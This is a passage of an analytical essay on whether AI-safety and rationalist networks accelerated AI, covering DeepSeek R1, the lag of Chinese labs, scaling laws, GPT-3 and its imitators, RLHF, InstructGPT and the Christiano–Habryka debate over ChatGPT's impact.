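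The next month DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but hadn't published its method. DeepSeek's method was to give the model problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics questions, and have it try each one 16 times. Each attempt then got a score

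A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that four of the 16 are correct. Each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the correct ones. Comparing attempts with each other in this way saves the cost of training a second network to estimate how well the model ought to be doing. An early version, which DeepSeek trained without showing it any examples of human reasoning, went from 16% to 71% on a difficult American mathematics competition. The final R1 did about as well as o1.

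In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo called R1 a clever mix of methods, but not a groundbreaking technology like back-propagation or the transformer. This seems about right, though OpenAI's GPT-3 wasn't a new technology in that sense either. The new thing about GPT-3 was the decision to train such a large model, and DeepSeek didn't have to be the first to make that decision.

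### How far behind they are now

DeepSeek is now one of many Chinese AI developers. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Moonshot makes Kimi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes GLM. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is especially strong in video. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. One is the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

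Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI had committed to its own set in advance and included some that nobody outside could have practised on.

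Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, did better in some respects. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it topped a ranking of models at building web pages, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four.

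More recent estimates are mixed. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. Other analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are hard to interpret because a few points on a test can represent a month of progress or a year.

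Liang himself may be more pessimistic than any of them. Kuber's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* summarises what seems to be a leaked transcript of Liang talking to investors in May 2026. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek is one to two years behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute. These figures come from a single machine-translated document, so they may be wrong.

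### Close to a discovery, or just good at copying?

If Chinese labs can match an American model in seven months, that is how long they take to follow someone who has already shown that an approach works. A lab that goes first also has to come up with the approach, persuade someone to pay for it, and abandon other approaches that looked just as promising. It therefore doesn't follow that Chinese labs would have built the model themselves about seven months later.

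Some Chinese labs may also have followed American ones very directly, through *distillation*, in which a lab trains its model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to get them. The Republican chairs who wrote the foreword want the United States to rely less on Chinese models, so they have a reason to emphasise copying. But thezvi also thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled", which might help explain why its results are so uneven. If a lab relies on distillation, its progress isn't evidence of what it would have done without a model to distil.

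The Chinese labs have clearly also become good at research of their own. A lab can't learn to run thousands of Huawei chips together through distillation, and nobody could have copied multi-head latent attention from an American model's answers. Most of the labs' research is on getting more out of limited hardware, as we'd expect from companies that can't buy as many chips as they want.

R1 is better evidence than PanGu-α that a discovery was near, because DeepSeek had less to copy than Huawei did. Huawei's team could read a long paper about GPT-3. DeepSeek knew that o1 worked and that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, but had to find a method itself, which took about four months. Moonshot published a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. Since both labs found much the same method so quickly without instructions, it probably wasn't far from what people already knew,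 and I'd guess that someone would have found it within a year or two even if OpenAI hadn't. But both labs applied it to large language models, which they had begun to build only after ChatGPT.

The earlier models are more useful for estimating how long the engineering takes. Huawei and its partners announced a model of GPT-3's size at most eleven months after reading about GPT-3, using different chips and a different language. So if OpenAI had never existed and a Chinese company had gone first, building the model might have added only about a year. Any much longer delay would have come from waiting for someone to decide that such a model was worth building.

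Liang's interviews suggest that this wait could have been long in China. He told Yu that big companies find it hard to do pure research or training, because they respond to business demand. In his account, Chinese cloud companies didn't have the equipment for large-scale training until 2022, when developers of driverless cars began to rent it. Those customers had nothing to do with OpenAI or AGI, so the equipment would probably have arrived at about the same time without rationalists, though for the purpose of teaching cars to drive.

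## Who else would have trained very large language models

By the spring of 2020, at least half a dozen companies could have paid for a model like GPT-3, but only OpenAI had trained one. How much rationalist networks affected when such models appeared depends largely on how long someone else would have taken to decide that one was worth the money.

### The belief that size would be enough

The idea that machines would become intelligent mostly by getting bigger is older than the rationalist community. In 1998 Hans Moravec wrote that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because researchers' computers were too weak. He expected affordable computers to match the brains of small animals in the 2010s and human brains in the 2020s. He thought supercomputers would match human brains sooner, but that their owners would keep them for more prestigious work, such as physics simulations,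 so AI researchers would have to wait until about $1,000 bought enough computing power.

Gwern points out in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AlexNet, which a graduate student trained on two gaming cards, roughly fits Moravec's account of how AI researchers normally get their computers. GPT-3 doesn't fit it, because its training compute cost about $5 million and OpenAI trained it on a supercomputer that Microsoft supplied. If Moravec was right, GPT-3 came early because OpenAI had more computing power than AI researchers normally get.

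In December 2014, while he worked at Google, Ilya Sutskever ended a conference talk on machine translation by promising success to anyone who trained a very big neural network on a very big dataset. In a later remark that Gwern quotes, he said that the ideas behind deep learning had existed for some time, but people had lacked data, computing power and, finally, the conviction that combining them would work.

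Gwern names Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei as people who foresaw what scaling would do. Legg and Amodei had ties to rationalist networks, but Legg had read Kurzweil, and Amodei learned about scaling from Baidu's speech recogniser. MIRI, the rationalists' research institute, spent most of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised agents and paid little attention to neural networks. So researchers didn't need rationalists to tell them that scaling would work, but it may have taken people with unusual beliefs about AGI to spend millions of dollars testing the idea.

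### Three groups find the same curve

Scaling became easier to defend once people had measured how much it helped. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments at Baidu that used roughly 50 years of GPU time. The researchers trained networks to translate, predict text, label images and recognise speech, using increasingly large samples of data. Once a sample was big enough for the network to do better than guessing, the network's error followed a *power law*, meaning each tenfold increase in data cut the error by the same percentage. Better network designs lowered the error at every sample size but did not make it fall faster as data increased.

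By their figures, ten times as much data cut errors by about half in speech and image recognition, by a quarter in translation, and by only 14% in predicting the next word. Error was measured differently for each task, so the comparison is rough. Still, these curves would have given anyone at Baidu with one large budget good reason to spend it on speech.

Academics at MIT and elsewhere soon studied how error depends on model size as well as data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) gives a formula with one term that shrinks as the data grows, another that shrinks as the network grows, and a constant for the error that neither can remove. Using networks with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, the researchers could predict a full-sized network's error to within about 5%. But their largest network had only 41 million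 parameters.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar work at OpenAI with transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They knew about Baidu's study, but Rosenfeld's paper came out after they had finished their own experiments, so the two groups seem to have reached similar formulas independently. OpenAI's simplest formula is

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

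Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over many tokens. Doubling N reduces the loss by 5%. For 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.3, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in ten. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, it gives a loss of 1.6, or about one in five, if there is enough text to train on.

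A formula that predicts a model's loss from its training compute makes it much easier to ask for money. OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from much smaller runs, some with a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). But nobody could calculate from the loss what a model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

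OpenAI's researchers also worked out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this advice led towards very large models such as GPT-3. By contrast, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that twice as much text called for a word-prediction model only about 1.6 times as large. DeepMind showed in 2022 that OpenAI's recipe had made models too big for their text, so a rival who trusted Baidu's curves might have trained a smaller model on more text and got a similar result for the same money. Without OpenAI's paper, other labs might therefore not have built a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

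Somebody would very likely have found scaling laws without rationalist networks, since two other groups did. But OpenAI's research had several ties to those networks. Kaplan, a physicist, and McCandlish led it with guidance from Amodei, and all three later helped found Anthropic. They thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, for comments. Open Philanthropy partly funded Kaplan's next work on the subject, according to the acknowledgements in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), but this doesn't establish that he had its money before GPT-3.

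### Who pushed for each GPT

The first GPT came out of mainstream deep learning. Alec Radford had left college to co-found a machine learning start-up, and joined OpenAI in 2016. In 2017 he, Sutskever and another colleague trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons came to track whether a review was favourable, although the network was given no sentiment labels. Sutskever took this as support for his view that a network has to understand text to predict it well. After Google published the transformer, Radford and Sutskever switched to that design. In June 2018 they and two colleagues published GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters and took a month to train on eight GPUs.

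GPT-2, released in February 2019, was essentially a larger version of the original GPT, with 1.5 billion parameters. Radford's team trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei, by then a research director, became directly involved with GPT-2, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). The model wrote surprisingly fluent paragraphs, but it answered only 4% of the questions in one standard test of factual knowledge.

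GPT-3 was mostly Amodei's project. Big Technology reports that he got 50–60% of OpenAI's computing power for it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) credits him with designing and leading the research, and Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would bring further gains. It credits Radford with first showing that language models can pick up a task from examples in their input, and Sutskever with advocating early for scaling them up. It also thanks Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both safety researchers, for early discussions of scaling.

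"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes eight models that OpenAI trained, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI tested them without any further training for particular tasks. Each model got a description of the task and either no examples, one example, or typically between 10 and 100. On a set of trivia questions, the largest model, GPT-3, answered 64% correctly with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with more. The last score beat every earlier system trained specifically to answer such questions without looking anything up. On average across 42 tests, larger models gained more from the examples. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

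Brown and colleagues had thought it plausible that this ability would grow with size, but Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of how much. Training a very large model was therefore a gamble, and the people who took it had different reasons. According to IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, the journalist Karen Hao describes OpenAI's leaders this way: Sutskever was a deep learning absolutist, Altman saw rapid scaling as the fastest path to dominance, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, concentrated on the engineering. None of these attitudes requires effective altruism.

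If Amodei and the colleagues who later left with him had never joined, OpenAI would still have had leaders who wanted larger models. According to a passage from Hao's book that henryaj quotes, the company had already trained a model modestly larger than GPT-2. Without Amodei's group, it might have reached GPT-3's size in two or three steps instead of one, perhaps a year or two later.

### What Nvidia and Microsoft were doing

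Language models were also growing outside OpenAI. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a "gold rush" of ever larger models after the success of Google's BERT in 2018. By early 2020 Microsoft had built the largest, and both Microsoft and Nvidia were working on ways to fit such models into memory.

The usual training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer must store a record of recent adjustments as well as the parameter itself. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs about 2,800 gigabytes. The best GPUs in general use at the time held 32 gigabytes, so engineers had to spread the model over nearly 90 of them to train it.

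In August 2019 Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software that splits the calculations in each layer of a network among several GPUs. Nvidia's engineers used it on 512 GPUs to train a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters. That October, Microsoft researchers published ZeRO, a method that divides the numbers stored during training among GPUs instead of giving each GPU a full copy. They said they aimed to train models with a trillion parameters. In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters trained using ZeRO and Megatron-LM.

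These projects are better evidence of replaceability than anything that came after GPT-3, because engineers at two rich companies were building tools for models of GPT-3's size and larger before OpenAI published it. Nvidia sells the chips, so it had a commercial reason to encourage huge models. It also employed people who had worked on scaling at Baidu, such as Mostofa Patwary, who co-authored both Baidu's 2017 study and the Megatron-LM paper.

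However, these companies weren't fully independent of OpenAI. Nvidia's model was an enlarged GPT-2, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, so its managers had reason to take OpenAI's ideas seriously. Both companies also seem to have used their models largely to show off their software. A company can build tools that handle a trillion parameters quite cheaply, without planning to pay for a training run that needs them.

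### The argument in 2020

A few months after GPT-3 came out, people were already debating whether anyone else would have built it. Gwern accepted that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people, but thought "they lack a vision". He considered Google Brain too practical to spend millions on an experiment with no product in sight. DeepMind, he argued, expected to reach AGI by inventing the right algorithm for each function of the brain, and would pay to scale up an algorithm only after seeing it work. OpenAI had less money than DeepMind and couldn't hope to win with the same approach, so he thought it had little to lose by betting on larger models.

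One reader answered that a company didn't need a theory of AGI to train a very large language model, because everyone could see that bigger models worked better and training one cost less than $5 million. Nvidia had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought. The reader argued that without OpenAI's conviction, other companies would have scaled up one paper at a time, and that the difference was "at best a handful of years".

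Gwern replied that for years before 2012, companies could have used networks like AlexNet to beat their competitors, but none did until a student could afford the hardware. The precedent is fair but imperfect, because an executive in 2012 had few successes to go on, whereas by 2020 deep learning had already transformed speech recognition, translation and Go.

The two gave fairly similar estimates of the delay but disagreed about whether it mattered. The critic thought a couple of years would make little difference to safety research, while Gwern thought a handful of years would decide who built AGI first and might be a large fraction of all the time left. Hao goes further than either and argues that only OpenAI could have started the race to scale. She attributes this to its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, so even she doesn't give rationalists all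 the credit or blame.

Gwern considered the labs one by one, which can make the wait look longer than it would have been. Suppose five companies could afford to train a GPT-3 and each had a one in five chance per year of deciding to do it. The chance that at least one decides within a year is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If each company's yearly chance is one in ten, the result falls to 41%. This assumes the companies decide independently, but their researchers read the same papers and shared many doubts, so if one company hesitated, the others probably did too.

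Gwern proposed testing whether rivals had changed their minds by seeing who else built such models. By October 26, 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had announced another dense model larger than Turing-NLG. A dense model uses all its parameters on every word. Google had published GShard, a 600-billion-parameter translation system, but it was a mixture of experts, not a dense model. The following March, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) still listed GPT-3 as the largest known dense language model.

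This public record was misleading. In November 2020, weeks after Gwern's count, DeepMind was training Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters that it did not announce for a year. By May 2022, when Gwern wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and both DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Gwern judged that DeepMind had changed course fairly quickly and Google Brain somewhat more slowly. In 2020 Gwern had expected few organisations to change their approach because of GPT-3, so these labs changed faster than the theory that they lacked vision would suggest.

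A company's doubts probably weren't very deep if a single result can overcome them within months, and a less dramatic result might have been enough. Brown and colleagues found no sharp threshold at 175 billion parameters. Their 13-billion-parameter model could already learn from examples in its prompt, though less well, so Microsoft or Google could in principle have noticed the same ability in a model they already had. But researchers usually trained a model further on each task before testing it, and a larger model tested that way tends to look like only a slight improvement on the previous one. Gwern observed that even GPT-3's results on the standard benchmarks gave little idea of how much more it could do.

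### How quickly others followed

The table lists the main dense models of the period. The last column gives the number of months from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 to each later announcement.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training began before GPT-3 was public? | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | yes | – |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | yes | – |
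| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | yes | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | – | – |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 200 billion | no | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | no | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | no | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | no | 17 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | no | 19 |
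| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | no | 23 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | no | 24 |

The three models begun before GPT-3 was public were all less than a tenth of its size, and the seven begun afterwards were all at least as large. Four of the seven had between 175 and 204 billion parameters. Companies in China, South Korea, Israel and the United States were unlikely to settle on such a narrow range independently, which strongly suggests that they were aiming for GPT-3's size. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, made Jurassic-1 just 3 billion parameters larger than GPT-3.

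These followers show how widely the money and skill to train very large models had spread. Naver, a South Korean search company, had bought a supercomputer by October 2020 and announced its model seven months later. Nvidia and Microsoft combined their software to build a model three times the size of GPT-3. Apart from DeepMind, none of the followers in the table owed its existence to rationalists. The case for replaceability would be nearly settled if they had all started before the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020.

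But how quickly a lab followed GPT-3 doesn't show how long it would have waited to train such a model if nobody else had. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb had been that it was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer". Wiener didn't measure the 50%, but knowing that something can be done does help others do it. Before GPT-3, a team that wanted to train a model ten times larger than any other had to persuade its managers that performance would keep improving up to that size, whereas afterwards it could show them GPT-3's results.

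Besides learning that a model like GPT-3 was possible, its imitators learned much about how to build one. Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, the learning rates and the method for filtering web pages, each of which saved imitators some failed experiments.

Announcement dates can also make followers look slower than they were. DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020, about seven months after GPT-3, and could have announced it a year earlier than it did. Nobody in the table was racing to be first, and many companies that might have wanted such a model could rent GPT-3 from OpenAI. So a determined company could probably have built one in well under a year. Without OpenAI's example, most of the delay would have come before any company decided to build one.

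The models from before GPT-3 give a rough idea of how long this might have taken. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the largest dense language model announced by anyone outside OpenAI doubled from 8.3 to 17 billion parameters. If it had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached 175 billion in about October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. If it had doubled once a year, it would have reached that size in mid-2023, three years after GPT-3. Two data points are too few to show which pace was more likely, or whether growth would have stalled. But each step would have been cheap for Microsoft or Google and would have produced a slightly better model, so they could have kept going without having to trust that a much larger model would work. A delay of one and a half to three years seems more plausible than one of a few months or a decade.

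That estimate is for a world with GPT-2 but without GPT-3. Nvidia had used GPT-2's design for its own model, and Microsoft compared Turing-NLG with GPT-2. If GPT-2 hadn't existed either, the two companies might have kept enlarging models like BERT, which are poor at writing, and a large general text predictor could have taken even longer to appear.

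## Human feedback and ChatGPT

The models that companies built in 2021 and 2022 to copy GPT-3 shared its main weakness as a product, which was that they had only learned to continue text. Such a model may answer a question with three more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. OpenAI fixed this mostly with RLHF. RLHF is the clearest case of research motivated by fear of dangerous AI becoming part of an enormously popular product. Whether that research sped up AI depends on how good the alternatives were and on who else would have tried RLHF.

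### Learning what people like

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. This works well for a video game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how well an egg is scrambled. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained a second network to predict what people like, and used its predictions as the reward. Christiano and his coauthor Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Leike and his coauthor Shane Legg at DeepMind. They linked the difficulty of specifying a reward to the worry that AI systems might pursue aims other than ours, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

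A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The second network, called a *reward model*, gave each clip a score R and used the scores to predict the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Chess ratings predict results in much the same way. Training adjusted the scores whenever the predictions were wrong. Meanwhile, the program learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and people compared clips of this new behaviour.

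Training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The program beat a standard method at a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

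The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly.

### Earlier work without the worry

Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as making human feedback work with large neural networks, and they named many predecessors. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, published TAMER, a method in which a program learns to predict the approval or disapproval signaled by a person watching it. In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had people compare a robot's attempts at a task. Christiano's group followed the same basic approach, and its way of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. These earlier researchers mostly wanted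 ordinary people to be able to teach machines, and had no evident connection to worries about superintelligence.

Other people were applying human judgements to language. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues tried to improve eBay's machine translation with customers' star ratings. The ratings were too unreliable, but the team got better results using customers' search behaviour. So at least one company without rationalist ties had a commercial reason to try something like RLHF within a year of the 2017 paper.

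The basic idea was therefore very replaceable, but it's less clear that someone else would soon have made it practical for large models. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show otherwise because his more ambitious safety proposals, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, needed the same techniques.

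He also wanted to use the method on language models early on. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him try it, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then built a team at OpenAI that produced a working version in 2019, and Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. A company with only a product in mind might well have given up after the first attempt, or waited for better language models before trying at all.

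### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is *supervised* training, and used about 13,000 requests.
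2. For another 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model practised on 31,000 requests and learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

The third step needs a safeguard, because a language model can find strange answers that the reward model wrongly likes. The researchers therefore trained it to maximise roughly

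r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the language model now gives to its answer, and p_old is the probability it gave before the third step. The constant β sets how heavily the model pays for drifting away from what it learned by imitation.

Contractors who compared answers to requests from OpenAI's customers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 got a carefully written introduction with examples. The two stages of extra training together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

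The 1.3-billion result doesn't measure how much RLHF added, since InstructGPT had also learned from written answers and GPT-3 hadn't. A more useful comparison is between the full-sized InstructGPT and a model of the same size trained only on written answers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, so reinforcement learning made a clear difference. But they also preferred the model trained only on written answers to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt.

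Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on a collection of tasks that Google researchers had assembled in 2021 to teach models to follow instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to this version 78% of the time. Google's collection consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying text, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. Google was already teaching models to follow instructions without RLHF, but it was using the wrong examples for a chatbot. Anyone who wanted better examples could have got them fairly easily.

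### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. Leike, who by then led alignment research at OpenAI, later said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

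The introduction to *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. According to *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), he made the final decision to launch it only two weeks beforehand, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to prepare. About 10% of an early test group had been using it every day, but the team only later took this as a sign that people would keep using it. By January, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster.

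### Christiano and Habryka disagree

Less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said that supervised training worked nearly as well, that other makeshift fixes could do a lot, and that the more valuable the technique became, the more certain it was that someone else would develop it. He roughly guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

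He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have created a different kind of overhang. People would have kept underestimating language models, then realised their mistake and invested more abruptly. This resembles the argument that late starters would have caught up quickly, but it is more convincing here because the models already existed and nobody had to build new factories to find out what they could do.

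Habryka was baffled that anyone could say this right after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. No other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He recalled that safety researchers had told him RLHF was valuable because others probably wouldn't do it. When he warned that it would help commercialise AI, they replied that companies would already be working on it if that were true.

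Christiano answered that ChatGPT's other advantages mattered much more. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, and anyone could try it easily. GPT-3.5 was also a good deal better than GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed the progress. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

He pointed to two models that OpenAI had sold to developers before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the earlier one, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and the later one, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better. Someone who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed that the big improvement had come with the earlier model. This is decent evidence that OpenAI could have managed without reinforcement learning, but not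 that it could have managed without human feedback, because people's ratings determined which answers the earlier model imitated.

Habryka replied that supervised training gives a company much less control, especially over whether a chatbot gives controversial replies, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. This fits the history fairly well, since Google had kept Meena private partly out of concern about what it might output. A technique that prevented embarrassing replies could therefore matter more to executives than one that improved the average reply.

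### Would Schulman have done it anyway?

Christiano doubted that nobody else would have used RLHF. He thought Schulman's team would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had invented the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's third step, and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed.

Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example. He thought Schulman cared about safety and would probably have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

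Schulman did have ties to safety research, as Habryka said. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and Christiano in 2016, and in 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. But he had also spent years at OpenAI making AI more capable, and he left Anthropic after about six months. It seems unlikely that a warning about commercialisation would have stopped him.

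Habryka reasonably demanded evidence from unconnected labs, and Christiano didn't name one. DeepMind had used RLHF in a chatbot called Sparrow, which it described in September 2022, but Irving was one of the project's leaders. Google's LaMDA, developed without Christiano's influence, came closer to being an independent substitute. By the time ChatGPT came out, Google had used people's ratings to train a filter that chose among LaMDA's possible replies, but not to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning.

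### One to four weeks, or eight to sixteen

Habryka compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that the total varies by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on things like how well products do. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that amount to reach $10 billion, which he thought quite plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

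Christiano at first found the figure totally unreasonable. He argued that if Habryka gave similar credit to GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else that mattered, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation to be explained. He then realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano accepted. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted a single year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

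Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, so he gave each dollar three to five times the weight. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and his final estimate was eight to sixteen weeks.

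Another commenter thought Habryka's investment total was several times too high. If so, $10 billion would be a larger share of all investment, and by Christiano's reasoning it would bring AGI forward by more. But it would be harder to believe that a single product was worth that much. The multiplier of three to five is even less reliable, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about it.

Both ranges apply to the release of ChatGPT, not the invention of RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. This doesn't account for the possibility that someone else would have developed it.

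*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which the AI safety company Conjecture published three weeks after Christiano's post, raises another objection, that a small early step can have large effects later because progress is exponential. But if AI improves by the same percentage every week, a lab that gains a week at the start is still only one week ahead ten years later, even though the gap in ability has grown. The lead in time grows only if the early step also makes later progress faster.

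Conjecture's other points are stronger. If thirty safety researchers each made AI arrive three days sooner, as Christiano guessed he might have, together they would have made it arrive three months sooner. Useful tricks can also go unnoticed for years. People around the text game AI Dungeon discovered that a language model does better if it writes out its reasoning step by step, but the trick took a few years to become widely known. If labs could miss something so easy to try, they could also have been slow to adopt RLHF.

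### Sydney

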